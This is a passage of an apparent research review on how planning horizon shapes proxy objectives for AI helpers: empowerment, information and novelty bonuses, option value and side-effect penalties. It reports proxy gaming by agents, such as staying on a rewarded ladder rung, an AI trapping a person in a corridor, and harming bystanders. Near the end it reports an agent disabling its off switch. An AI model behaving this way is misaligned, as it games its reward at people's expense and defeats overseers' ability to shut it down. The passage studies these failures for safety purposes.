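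This combination can work only if the learned values extend far enough ahead to include the benefits of using an option. The designer also has to decide how many points of reward a bit is worth. At two points per bit, the helper would need to plan more than 10 steps ahead.

Another commenter imagined an AI system that sits a person in front of a box, encrypts whatever she types, and uses the result to determine the fate of the universe. Every message leads to a different future, so she has enormous empowerment, but she can't tell which message leads to which future. A longer horizon makes the box more attractive to a system that maximizes empowerment. With 26 keys, one keystroke gives her up to 4.7 bits of empowerment and twenty give her up to 94, while a person in the closed 5×5 room can never have more than 4.64.

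Cannell anticipates part of this problem. He points out that some sequence of keystrokes would give any of us control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but we have no feasible way to find it. He suggests counting only futures that a person could realistically bring about. Heitzig and Potham's measure of power is similar. If the box offers 1,000 futures and she has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting any particular one she wants, her power is about −10 bits by their formula, while her ordinary empowerment is about +10 bits.

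The commenters also discussed a person who decides, after a long and full life, that she wants to die. Death reduces her empowerment to zero at every later step, so the measured loss grows with the horizon. Cannell accepts that a system devoted only to her empowerment would oppose her decision, and he thinks a well-aligned system should too. He imagines a happy man who becomes suicidal because of a brain tumour, and who would have wanted protection if asked before he fell ill. Another commenter replied that several countries permit euthanasia and that it can be the moral choice. The tumour example is persuasive about treatable illness, but it doesn't settle what to do about a considered decision that no treatment would change.

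### When a step towards the goal earns reward

Keeping the traveller at the junction treats a means as an end. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* shows that a proxy can fail this way even if it includes the real goal and values it correctly.

The paper's example has three states. An agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. Each time it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward, M. After one step at the goal, it returns to the common state.

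With ε = 0.01 and M = 100, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time in the common state and about 1% in each of the others. Its average true reward is 0.97 per step, the best possible. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible.

Now suppose a designer gives the intermediate state a proxy reward of 5, because reaching it is a sign of progress, and leaves the other rewards unchanged. Always moving on then earns an average proxy reward of 1.03 per step, while staying earns 5. Staying earns more even though the goal is worth 20 times as much, because the agent can collect the 5 at every step but has to wait about 100 steps after each visit to the goal.

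The agent's horizon determines whether this mistake does any harm. Once the agent is in the intermediate state, it can move on and get 100 points at the next step, or stay and get 5 points at every step. It moves on when γ is below about 0.96, which earns the best possible true reward, and stays when γ is higher. If the designer had given the intermediate state 2 points instead of 5, the agent would stay only when γ was above about 0.99. With anything below 0.99 points, it would move on at every γ. A longer horizon therefore makes the agent sensitive to smaller mistakes in the proxy.

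These mistakes can easily come from human feedback. In the paper's opening example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. The usual way of learning a reward from people's choices assumes that they compare only the rewards in the examples they are shown. If people also consider what each example is likely to lead to, the learned reward mixes up how good a state is with how good its likely consequences are.

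*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* considers an extreme case in which people compare single steps and judge them by their long-run prospects. It proves that the learned reward then equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. With the numbers above, the learned reward would be 0 for the common state, 97 for the intermediate state and 99 for the goal. An agent that maximised its average learned reward would never leave the intermediate state. Even a proxy that is 97% true reward and 3% long-run value produces the same result, and one with 2% long-run value comes very close.

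Something similar happened in the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where an agent had to use a ladder to reach a key. A model of human feedback rewarded it for reaching the top rung. The agent stayed there indefinitely because it could earn that reward repeatedly, while finishing the level would have ended the game. The paper also describes a hypothetical AI therapist for obsessive compulsive disorder, trained to value each short period in which a patient resists a compulsion. A cured patient would stop coming, so the therapist could score better by repeating short exercises forever.

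An environment is vulnerable when its best states are hard to return to and the agent can stay as long as it likes in a promising but unrewarding state. Having money in a savings account is a good example of such a state, and so is almost any position that keeps options open.

#### Rewarding progress without rewarding delay

One remedy, which the paper credits to Ng and colleagues (1999), is to reward changes in position instead of position. The designer gives each state a score, Φ, and adds a bonus of γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) at every step. If the intermediate state has a score of 5, the others have 0, and γ is 0.99, the agent gains 4.95 when it enters that state, loses 0.05 for each further step it stays, and loses 5 when it leaves. After discounting, these amounts add up to zero however long it stays, so the bonus can't change which policy is best.

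However, this remedy doesn't make empowerment work as a stand-alone proxy. If Φ is the person's empowerment and the helper has no other reward, every policy gets the same total, so the helper has no reason to prefer one to another. If the designer already has a good estimate of the true reward, the bonus can speed up the helper's learning, but it can't replace that estimate.

### Having a child

Myers and colleagues give the example of a family that decides to have a child, another case where people give up options for something they want for its own sake. A Commonweal essay on falling birth rates notes that people often treat the decision as a calculation with high costs and few practical benefits. *Should you have children*, an overview of posts on the forum LessWrong, lists losing control over one's time among the arguments against and simply liking children among the arguments for.

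Suppose caring for a child halves the number of ways a parent could spend each day for 18 years. Her empowerment is then 1 bit lower on each of about 6,570 days. A helper that considers only one day counts a loss of 1 bit, while one that adds up the whole period without discounting counts a loss of 6,570 bits, and neither counts her love for the child.

Cannell acknowledges that living things driven by empowerment alone would never mate, and that an AI system devoted to a few specific people "may seek to end reproduction". He adds that children tend to be allies of their parents and can help them live longer, so over 50 years a child might increase a parent's options. But a helper that approved of children for this reason would still object to a child who was likely to need lifelong care.

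Learned short-term values don't help much here either. Parents' care for their children often lasts the rest of their lives, so it is a long-term value, and it isn't a desire for more options. To respect it, the helper would have to learn about the long-term part of human values, which empowerment was supposed to cover.

He suggests empowering humanity broadly instead of a few individuals, which would include the child's options. But a helper that adds up everyone's empowerment will favour a birth whenever the child's options outweigh the options the parents lose, even if the parents don't want a child.

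### Two agents in a maze

An AI system that maximises a person's options may also need to gather options of its own. Cannell accepts that altruistic and selfish AI systems would at first behave very similarly, because both would seek power for themselves. How long they remain similar depends on their horizons. It therefore matters whether an AI system tends to gain options at a person's expense.

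Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, studied this in a 31-cell maze with two simulated agents, one representing a person and the other an AI. They drew the two agents' rewards independently, so neither agent had a reason to help or harm the other for its own sake. The simulated person first learned the best policy for each of her possible reward functions while the AI moved at random. Harris and Suo then froze her policies and let the AI learn its best response, to represent an AI that learns much faster than a person can adapt.

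For every pair of positions, they computed each agent's POWER (its average future reward across the reward functions) and then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER. A negative correlation means positions that are good for one agent tend to be bad for the other.

| Rule | γ = 0.1 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents can share a cell | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Agents cannot share a cell | −0.45 | −0.45 |

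A longer horizon made the conflict milder when the agents could share a cell. When they couldn't, the correlation was the same at both horizons, but for different reasons.

At γ = 0.1, when the agents couldn't share a cell, both did badly if they stood next to each other, because each blocked one of the other's moves. This gave them a shared interest in staying apart, which made the correlation less negative than when they could share cells. In one position where the AI was next to the person, her POWER was 0.680 if they could share a cell and 0.640 if they couldn't.

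At γ = 0.99, the AI had the most POWER when the person was in a dead-end corridor and it was close enough to trap her there. Her POWER in that corridor was low because the AI could trap her. Harris and Suo report that signs of this blocking strategy appeared fairly abruptly above γ = 0.9, although they did not publish the data for values between 0.9 and 0.99. In the Dead End experiment, by contrast, a longer look-ahead stopped the helper from blocking the leader. That helper was counting the leader's options, whereas the AI in the maze benefited from its own.

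Part of the conflict comes from how the experiment defines rewards. Each agent's reward depends on where both agents are, so whenever the AI moves, the person faces a new set of rewards. If each agent's reward depended only on its own cell and agents could share cells, they would not affect each other, and the correlation would be exactly 0 at every γ. The correlations of −0.54 and −0.32 therefore don't show that two agents with unrelated goals must get in each other's way. The trapped person is better evidence of conflict, because a physical obstacle can be useful to an AI under many kinds of reward.

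A correlation also doesn't measure how much either agent loses. Harris and Suo say they based their conclusions on examples rather than a systematic study. Early tests also suggested that the AI's behaviour during the person's training affects the results fairly strongly.

They found that giving the two agents more similar goals reduces the conflict, and that identical rewards eliminate it. Aligning the goals is a reasonable reply, but it gives up the main attraction of empowerment, that a helper wouldn't need to know the person's goals. A helper that values only the person's options would at least have no direct reason to trap her, though it could still have a reason to trap somebody else.

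### Bystanders

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tested how a helper affects a person it isn't serving. Its 5×5 grids contained walls, boxes, a helper, a simulated user and a simulated bystander. The user and bystander each took the shortest route to a goal, earned one point on arrival and then got a new goal somewhere else.

The helper's reward at each step was an estimate of the user's effective empowerment. To compute it, the program tried each of the user's possible first moves, let everyone move at random for two more steps, and measured how much the first move affected where the user ended up. For comparison, Yang and colleagues trained other helpers to infer the user's goal and help with it. Neither kind of helper received a reward for the bystander's welfare.

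They generated 100 layouts for each of four ability levels. They counted a layout as disempowering if the bystander had less effective empowerment with the trained helper than with one that acted randomly.

| What the helper can do | Maximises user's empowerment | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
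| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The helpers that maximised empowerment therefore harmed the bystander in 27% to 56% of layouts. They did better than the goal-inferring helpers in every row, though the differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance.

In one layout, a helper that could only push boxes ended up standing on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. In another, a helper used boxes to build a narrow passage and then stood in it. When helpers could freeze the bystander, those that inferred goals froze him whenever he moved near the user, perhaps because his movements interfered with the user's progress. The empowerment estimate already assumed that he would move at random, which may be why the helpers using it had less reason to stop him.

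Some of these results are hard to interpret because they compare the trained helper with a random one. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the trained helper left him there because freeing him did nothing for the user. A random helper sometimes moves the box by accident, so a helper that did nothing would also count as disempowering him, although most people would distinguish between trapping someone and failing to free him.

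Yang and colleagues also prove that a bystander loses empowerment overall if the helper chooses actions that reduce his empowerment so often that his losses exceed his gains from its other actions. The proof gives a precise condition for this loss, but doesn't show how likely that condition is to hold or whether a longer horizon makes it more likely.

That last question also remains open, because the experiment always used a 3-step look-ahead and a γ of 0.99. A longer look-ahead might help the bystander, for instance if the helper cleared a distant corner that the user might later want to cross. But it might also lead the helper to build lasting barriers that raise its objective only after many steps, like the trap in the maze.

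#### Counting everyone's options

Yang and colleagues also tried including the bystander in the objective by adding the two people's empowerment together. They tested this in 110 further layouts, where each person had to fetch a key before reaching a goal. A helper that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. The combined objective increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned significantly less.

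Whether the user's loss is acceptable depends on how the helper should weigh one person against another, and measuring empowerment in bits already favours a particular answer. Suppose opening a gate reduces the user's reachable places from 16 to 8 and increases the bystander's from 1 to 3. The total falls from 17 to 11, so a helper that counted places would keep the gate shut. In bits, the total rises from 4 to 4.58, so a helper that added up empowerment would open it. If the user's bits counted double, the helper would keep it shut.

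Adding up people's empowerment in bits also ignores how it is distributed. One person with 16 options and another with 1 have 4 bits between them, the same as two people with 4 options each. Heitzig and Potham's objective avoids this by giving extra weight to the people with the least power. Cannell wants AI systems to empower humanity broadly but leaves open how to combine different people's empowerment, and suggests that doing so may require a theory of social choice.

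Long horizons make it harder to add up people's empowerment, because more people are affected. A helper that plans for the next hour can restrict its sum to the people in the building, but one that plans for the next century has to include people who don't exist yet, and its choices may influence who they are and how many there will be.

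## Novelty and information seeking over short and long horizons

Empowerment concerns what someone can do, while another family of proxies rewards an agent for what it finds out. These proxies are useful because an agent that never tries anything unfamiliar can't discover anything better. A novelty bonus rewards unfamiliar observations, and an information bonus rewards learning. An agent new to its surroundings often earns both at once, but over a long horizon the two bonuses can lead to very different behaviour.

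### When trying something new pays

An agent chooses between two options each turn. It knows that the first gives a reward of 0.8 every turn. The second is untried and equally likely to give 1 every turn or 0 every turn. Trying it once reveals which.

The untried option pays 0.5 on average the first time, so trying it costs 0.3 compared with the known option. Half the time, the agent then has a better option and gains 0.2 on every remaining turn. Otherwise it goes back to the known option and gains nothing more. On average, then, it gains 0.1 per remaining turn. Over H turns,

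gain from trying first = 0.1 × (H − 1) − 0.3

With one turn, the agent loses 0.3. With four turns it breaks even, with ten it gains 0.6, and with a hundred it gains 9.6. The agent learns exactly the same thing in each case, but it has more or less time to use it. An agent with ten turns should also try the new option straight away, because every turn of delay removes 0.1 from the gain. (When information arrives without any action, waiting can be better.)

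A long horizon alone doesn't make information useful, though. If the known option gave a reward of 1, trying the unknown option would still teach the agent one bit, but it would reduce the reward by 0.5 on average and could never lead to anything better, however many turns were left.

### The Gittins index

With an endless future and a discount factor γ, trying the new option is better when γ is above 0.75. That threshold corresponds to a horizon of about four steps, the same as the break-even point above.

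The mathematician John Gittins found a useful way to express this for any γ. How much would the known option have to pay per turn for the agent not to care which one it chose first? That amount is the Gittins index of the untried option. Call it λ. On the first turn, which carries a share 1−γ of the total weight, the untried option pays 0.5 on average. On all later turns, the agent gets 1 if the trial went well and λ if it didn't. So

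λ = 0.5(1−γ) + γ(0.5 + 0.5λ), which gives λ = 1/(2−γ)

| γ | Gittins index | Index minus average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.49 |

Gittins proved that when an agent has many such options, no policy does better than computing each option's index separately and always picking the highest. This holds if the options are independent, an option changes only when the agent picks it, and the future is endless with a constant γ. With a fixed number of turns, this rule is not always optimal.

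The last column shows the bonus that an agent should add to the untried option's average payoff. This bonus depends on the horizon, so a fixed bonus is correct at only one horizon. For example, a bonus of 0.3 is correct at γ = 0.75, but it would make a myopic agent give up reward for knowledge it never uses, and it would make an agent with γ = 0.99 too reluctant to try the untried option.

### How people respond to the number of choices left

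In *Humans use directed and random exploration to solve the explore-exploit dilemma* (2014), Robert Wilson and colleagues tested whether people explore more when they have longer to benefit. In their Horizon Task, participants chose between two slot machines whose payouts each varied around a fixed average. The experimenters dictated the first four choices of each game, and in some games participants saw three payouts from one machine and only one from the other. Participants then had either one free choice or six, and they knew how many.

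The analysis covers the first free choice, where the games differ only in how many choices are left. With six left, participants picked the less familiar machine more often than in the shorter games. They chose as if it were worth about 8 points more, on a scale of 1 to 100, than they would expect based on its past results. Their choices were also more erratic in the longer games, which is a cruder way to explore.

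Wang and Wilson (2026), in *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, found both effects again in 65 people. They gave participants each game twice, without telling them, to see how much of the erratic behaviour was random. At least 14% of the variability came from consistent responses to what was on the screen.

A simpler version comes closer to the two-option example. Wang, Gerken and colleagues, in *The effects of time horizon and guided choices on explore-exploit decisions*, gave 40 people two machines that each paid a fixed amount between 1 and 5 points. Participants saw what one machine paid and then had 1, 2, 5 or 10 free choices. If the two amounts are independent and all values are equally likely, a perfect player can be worked out by the same method as before:

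| Free choices | Perfect player tries the unknown machine | People tried it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60% of games | 70% |
| 5 | 60% of games | 72% |
| 10 | 80% of games | 74% |

People explored more when they had more time, but they adjusted less than they should have, exploring too much in the short games and slightly too little in the longest ones. Four rats choosing between feeders of sugar water did the opposite, trying the unknown feeder less often with six choices left than with one. Conditions change more often in short games, and Wang and colleagues considered whether this made the rats explore more, but a further experiment showed that it could not be the whole explanation.

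The most critical retest is Witte, Thalmann and Schulz's *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025), which tested 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. Both times, the group chose the less familiar machine more in the long games than in the short ones, but even in the long games people had little or no preference for it. Witte and colleagues concluded that people avoid uncertainty when time is short and avoid it less when there is more time, which is different from actively seeking information.

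Participants in the games that Witte and colleagues used also had little reason to seek information. Trying the less familiar machine never changed which machine looked better, so the extra information was useless even with six choices left. The games also hid the earlier payouts, which the original task kept on the screen.

Individual scores were unreliable too. The consistency of information seeking between the two sessions was only 0.30, where 1 means that people keep exactly the same relative positions. This matters for results such as the link that *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration* reports between a person's information seeking and how heavily she discounts later rewards. The theory predicts such a link, but a noisy score is weak evidence about any one person. A helper could reasonably assume that people in general want to explore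 more when they have more time, but it could not use a few games like these to work out how much a particular person wants to explore.

### Unpredictable things that teach nothing

The untried option could instead be a machine that tosses a fair coin every turn and gives a reward of 1 for heads and 0 for tails. If the agent knows this, the machine's Gittins index is 0.5 at every γ, because no result helps the agent predict the next one.

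A common novelty bonus rewards surprise, measured as −log₂ of the probability the agent had assigned to what it observed. A result with a probability of one half earns the agent one bit. In the original example, the agent earns this bit only once from the untried option, since it can predict the payouts perfectly after the first try, but it earns a bit from the coin machine every turn, indefinitely.

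If the designer makes each bit worth 0.4, the coin machine scores 0.9 per turn against 0.8 for the known option. The agent then plays the coin machine at every γ and loses an average of 0.3 in true reward per turn, or 3 over ten turns and 30 over a hundred.

An information bonus doesn't have this problem, because the agent's initial uncertainty limits the total bonus it can collect. An agent that starts with one bit of uncertainty can gain at most one bit of information. If the bonus is 0.4 per bit, an agent that maximises true reward plus the bonus gives up at most 0.4 in true reward over its whole life, which matters less the longer it lives.

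### The alarm environment

Viteri and colleagues built a small environment where several well-known bonuses lead an agent to avoid learning something. A machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. When the agent starts the machine, it must choose between two permanent modes.

- If it inspects, it learns at once whether the alarm will ever ring, but the machine's display then stays off for good.
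- If it plays, the display stays on and responds to its button presses with digits and random colours. The agent already knows the rule behind them, and it doesn't get the answer about the alarm.

The agent can hear the alarm in both modes. At the start, it assigns a 50% probability to the alarm never ringing, 25% to it ringing at the first opportunity, 12.5% to it ringing at the second, and so on.

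Inspecting gives strictly better evidence than playing. An agent that inspected could produce a convincing record of what a player would have seen by copying down what the alarm did and filling in the display with random numbers. An agent that played can only guess what inspection would have shown, because the alarm might still ring later, however long it has been silent.

#### Surprise

At the first step, both choices earn the same reward, two bits of surprise. The inspector sees the answer and a random colour, each with two equally likely values. The player sees one of four equally likely, meaningless symbols.

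After that, the player sees another random colour at every display step and earns another bit, while the inspector sees a blank display and earns nothing. Display steps alternate with alarm steps, where the player earns at least as much as the inspector because it knows less about when to expect a ring. Even if inspecting left the display on, an agent that maximised surprise would still skip the inspection. At γ = 0.9 it would earn about 0.6 bits more by doing so, because it would stay less certain about when the alarm will ring.

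#### Empowerment

Empowerment, the influence of an agent's actions on what it later observes, favours playing for a different reason. The agent's actions have an effect only while the display is on, when it can always change the next digit. This control is worth one bit at every display step. A longer look-ahead doesn't help, because it only changes which steps earn the bit.

#### Information gain

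Information gain rewards the agent for reducing its uncertainty about which world it is in. The inspector earns one bit immediately, while the player gets its information later, by listening to the alarm.

The formulas in the proofs give the following differences between the two choices, in bits:

| Reward | Choice that earns more | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surprise | Play | 0.76 | 5.3 | 50.7 |
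| Empowerment, one-step look-ahead | Play | 0.67 | 4.7 | 49.7 |
| Information gain | Inspect | 0.90 | 0.41 | 0.05 |

Viteri and colleagues prove that the choices in the second column are the same for every γ strictly between 0 and 1. With surprise or empowerment, a longer horizon makes the mistake more attractive because the player collects the mistake's extra bit more often.

A count-based bonus also fails. The bonus is 1/√(N+1) for an observation the agent has seen N times before. An agent that inspects sees almost nothing but blanks, while one that plays sees a mixture of symbols. Over 100 steps, the bonuses total at most 20.6 for inspecting and about 30 for playing. Viteri and colleagues prove that the policy that maximizes the total bonus skips inspection for every horizon of 64 steps or more. Over an infinite horizon without discounting, both totals are infinite, so the agent has no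 reason to prefer either activity.

These results describe agents that maximise their rewards perfectly. A real agent might inspect by accident during training, or combine the bonus with a true reward that depends on the answer. The environment is also unusually harsh because the choice at the start is permanent. But the results do show that these bonuses can go wrong even when agents plan far ahead.

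### Information gain without discounting

As γ approaches 1, the inspector's advantage in information gain shrinks to zero. The agent starts with two bits of uncertainty and, on average, will eventually resolve all of that uncertainty just by listening. If it values late information as much as early information, it has no reason to inspect.

This happens because there are infinitely many possible worlds, one for each delay. Viteri and colleagues prove that with a finite number of worlds, each with some chance of being the real one, a policy that provides strictly better evidence than another also earns strictly more total information gain without discounting. This is because the total depends only on the agent's uncertainty at the start and at the end, and any useful extra evidence lowers the uncertainty at the end.

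The guarantee doesn't cover how soon the evidence arrives. If the alarm had only a thousand possible delays, a player would know after the last of them whether it would ever ring. By the theorem's standard, playing and inspecting would then be equally good. But someone deciding whether to sleep next to the machine tonight would care how soon she found out, so a γ below 1 would represent her interests better.

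#### Rewards that depend on the route

Some rewards that measure changes in belief do depend on the route. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent faces four unknown bits, so there are 16 possible worlds. One action reveals all four bits at once. Another reveals three, one per step, and makes it impossible ever to learn the fourth.

A reward called Absolute adds up how far the probability of each world moves. When the agent learns everything at once, one probability rises by 15/16 and fifteen others each fall by 1/16, for a total of 1.875. When it learns a single bit, the probabilities of half the remaining worlds drop to zero and those of the other half double, for a total of 1. Learning three bits in succession therefore earns 1 + γ + γ².

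This is more than 1.875 when γ is above about 0.56, so a short-sighted agent chooses to learn everything and a far-sighted one chooses to learn less. The same reversal happens at about γ = 0.85 for a related reward, Hellinger, which compares the square roots of the probabilities. In the alarm environment, both rewards lead the agent to inspect at every γ, so a designer who tested them only there would not have seen the reversal. Ordinary information gain is 4 bits for the first action and at most 3 for the second, so an agent rewarded for it makes the right choice at every γ.

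### Which bonuses a longer horizon repairs

An information bonus works better with a longer horizon when the best evidence takes time to arrive. If one action reveals one bit now and another reveals two bits after ten steps, an agent that maximises discounted information gain chooses the first action at γ = 0.9, because the two later bits are worth 0.70 bits now. At γ = 0.99 they are worth 1.81, so the agent waits. Its choice changes at about γ = 0.93.

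A longer horizon doesn't fix bonuses for surprise, rare observations or empowerment in the alarm environment, because the agent can keep collecting them from a display it already understands. It can make bonuses that reward each change of belief worse, because it gives the agent a reason to spread its learning over more steps.

Even a repaired information bonus rewards gaining knowledge, which may not be what the person wants. Viteri and colleagues describe an agent that can read only one of two unknown bits. If one bit records whether a bridge is safe and the other records what colour it used to be, each is worth one bit of information gain at every γ. To choose the bit the person needs, the agent must know what they plan to do with the bridge.

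### Novelty search and temporary losses

Novelty can also guide a search through possible designs. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley developed novelty search, in which an evolutionary program selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones, regardless of how they score on the final objective.

Novelty search has the advantage that it allows temporary setbacks. For example, a program might evolve robots to cross a maze whose exit is just behind a long wall. If the program scores each robot by its distance from the exit, it keeps the ones that press against the wall and discards those that set off on the long way round, because their first steps take them further away. Novelty search keeps the robots that take the long way because they end up somewhere new.

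Scoring each candidate only on its own result amounts to setting γ = 0. Novelty search avoids the resulting trap without looking ahead. Because it never estimates whether a detour will be useful, it also keeps useless detours, as long as they are different.

The alternative is to estimate what a candidate's descendants might achieve. In *The Time Value of Evolution*, Siper, Khalifa and Togelius (2026) define the time value of a change as its expected benefit over all the remaining steps minus its expected benefit over one step. In the two-option example, trying the new option has an expected benefit of −0.3 over one turn and 0.6 over ten, so its time value with ten turns left is 0.9.

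In their experiments, a language model repeatedly rewrote programs for trading futures, while a controller learned when to ask for small, medium or large changes. They measured progress as the best Sharpe ratio so far (a measure of return relative to risk) on data that the search did not use, averaged over the search. One experiment, with 30 runs per controller on US Treasury bond futures, compared three lengths of credit:

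| Change in steps of credit | Improvement in Sharpe ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| From 1 to 4 | 0.399 | 0.146 to 0.630 |
| From 4 to 8 | 0.200 | −0.038 to 0.451 |
| From 1 to 8 | 0.599 | 0.411 to 0.795 |

Several steps of credit were clearly better than one, but the evidence doesn't establish that eight are better than four. A larger comparison, with 90 pairs of runs in three markets, isolates the effect of credit better. Both controllers made sequences of eight changes. One received credit for the best result that followed each change, and the other only for the change's immediate effect. The first controller was ahead by 0.394 during the search, and its final programs also did better on later market data, with an average Sharpe ratio of 1.32 against 0.86.

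The far-sighted controller's changes produced a program worse than the best one so far 54% of the time, compared with 60% for the short-sighted controller. Its setbacks were deeper on average (0.94 against 0.77), but a later program overtook the previous best after 48% of them, compared with 40% for the short-sighted controller. Siper and colleagues did not include novelty search in the comparison, so their results don't show whether estimating the value of a detour works better than accepting detours because they are new.

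## Option value, side-effect penalties and the growth of wealth

An agent sometimes learns more without trying anything. It can then be better to wait, as long as nobody closes off a choice in the meantime. Option value is the value of keeping that choice open.

### Waiting before an irreversible choice

Suppose a woman owns a valley and can build a dam there. The dam would earn 1 per period from now on, and nobody could ever remove it. If she waits one period, she earns nothing in that period, but a survey will tell her whether the valley has hot springs. There is a 1/4 chance that it does, and a resort there would earn 3 per period, provided she hasn't flooded the valley. If there are no springs, she builds the dam.

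Over T periods, building now earns T. Waiting earns nothing in the first period and an average of 3/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 3 = 1.5 in each later period.

| Periods | Build now | Wait | Value of the survey if she waits | Net gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 10 | 13.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 148.5 | 49.5 | 48.5 |

With an endless future and a discount factor γ, waiting is better when γ is above 2/3, which again corresponds to about three periods.

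*Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) analysed this kind of choice for land that could be developed or left wild, and Claude Henry published a similar analysis the same year. Even someone who doesn't mind risk should be more reluctant to do something irreversible if she takes into account what she expects to learn later. Economists call the benefit of waiting quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

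Economists have used "option value" for the quantities in both of the last two columns of the table. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, separates them. Quasi-option value is the value of learning given that she waits (4.5 over ten periods). The option value used in investment theory is the net value of waiting (3.5), which also counts the loss of one period's income.

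Waiting is better only when the horizon, T, is longer than 1 + 1/(2p) periods, where p is the chance of springs. At p = 5%, that means more than 11 periods. The results also assume that the owner must develop all of the land or none of it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some of them need modifying when the owner can develop any fraction of the land.

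The economist David Kreps gave a more general account in 1979, which he called preference for flexibility. He considered a person who chooses a menu today and an item from it later. If she always finds a larger menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and meets one further condition, she behaves as if she were unsure of her future tastes. She then values a menu by adding up the value of its best item under each possible taste. POWER, the average of the best reward over many reward functions, has the same form. An item that would not be the best for any of her tastes adds nothing, whereas a simple count of options would include it. The assumption that a larger menu is never worse excludes people who prefer fewer options to avoid temptation, such as those who would rather not have cigarettes in the house.

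Option value and empowerment differ once the survey is done. When the owner knows about the springs, she has no more reason to wait, so she builds something. A helper that maximised her open options would leave the valley empty forever, just as it would keep the traveller at the junction. But the owner could calculate her option value only because she knew what the dam and the resort would earn her. A designer who doesn't know the true reward can't do this, and AI researchers have tried using randomly chosen goals in place of the true reward.

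### A penalty for changing what the agent could do

A robot told to carry a box across a room may break a vase that stands in its way, because nobody mentioned the vase. Designers can't list every such side effect in advance. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, proposed a general penalty instead. Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, gives the agent its ordinary task reward R and subtracts a penalty for changing how well it could pursue a set of other goals:

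R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × [Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

∅ means doing nothing for one step. Qᵢ(s, a) is the discounted reward the agent could get for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and pursued only that goal afterwards. Dividing by the second sum expresses the change as a share of what the agent could achieve anyway, and λ is the weight the designer gives this change.

Each auxiliary goal gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1, so the goals contained no information about vases, people or anything else the designers cared about. The defaults were 30 auxiliary goals, λ = 0.67 and γ = 0.996.

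In one of the five small gridworlds, the shortest route to the goal pushes a crate into a corner, where it gets permanently stuck. An ordinary agent takes that route, but an agent trained with AUP takes a slightly longer one, pushing the crate aside to where it can still be moved. Five random goals were enough to produce this behaviour.

#### Varying the discount factor

Turner and colleagues also varied γ. When γ was low, the agent incurred a large penalty just for moving, because its auxiliary values depended on its immediate surroundings. In the crate level, the best setting was about 0.996. Performance got worse as γ rose closer to 1, because the agent needed more experience to learn the auxiliary values.

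A low γ can make the agent stand still, as a rough calculation shows. Reaching the goal ends the episode, and with it every auxiliary goal, so the agent incurs the full penalty of λ and keeps only 1 − 0.67 = 0.33. (If λ is above 1, it never finishes.) Suppose it collects auxiliary reward for each cell it enters. With γ near 0, only the next cell matters. Two random rewards differ by 1/3 on average, and their average size is 1/2, so the penalty for one ordinary step is about 0.67 × (1/3)/(1/2), or 0.45. This is more than the 0.33 the agent would keep from reaching the goal, so it does better to stand still.

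At γ = 0.996, each auxiliary goal can be worth nearly 250 in total, and a step that the agent can retrace changes this by at most about 1. The penalty for the step is therefore about 0.003. Suppose that wedging the crate cuts the number of final situations the agent can choose from 9 to 4. The average reward in the best of them falls from 0.9 to 0.8, and the penalty is 0.67 × 0.1/0.9, or 0.07. A two-step detour lowers the agent's score by less than 0.01, so the agent takes it. With a long horizon, the penalty falls mainly on changes that the agent can't undo.

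This sweep changed two horizons at once, because the same γ discounted both the auxiliary goals and the agent's own penalised reward. The results support lengthening the two horizons together, but they don't show which of the two needed to be long.

#### The off switch

A longer horizon can also weaken the penalty. In another level, the agent shuts down after two steps unless it disables its off switch, which it must do to reach its goal. The designers want it to accept the shutdown. An agent penalised only for losses of ability disabled the switch, since staying on doesn't take away any of its options. That is why AUP penalises gains in ability as well.

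But the formula above fails here too. It compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step and then pursuing the auxiliary goal, and the best way to pursue almost any goal is to disable the switch at the next step. If an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent stays on, disabling the switch now is worth 1/(1−γ) and waiting one step first is worth γ/(1−γ), so the difference is always 1. As a share of the value of waiting, that difference is 11% at γ = 0.9 and 0.4% at γ = 0.996.

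The remedy was to lengthen the comparison. A version with a model of the world predicted that if it did nothing for several steps, it would be shut off, so it left the switch alone. It got the best outcome in all five levels. The length of this inaction period didn't matter much as long as it included the shutdown. In a larger world, though, the designer would have to know roughly how long the relevant effects take.

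#### Does it help with goals revealed later?

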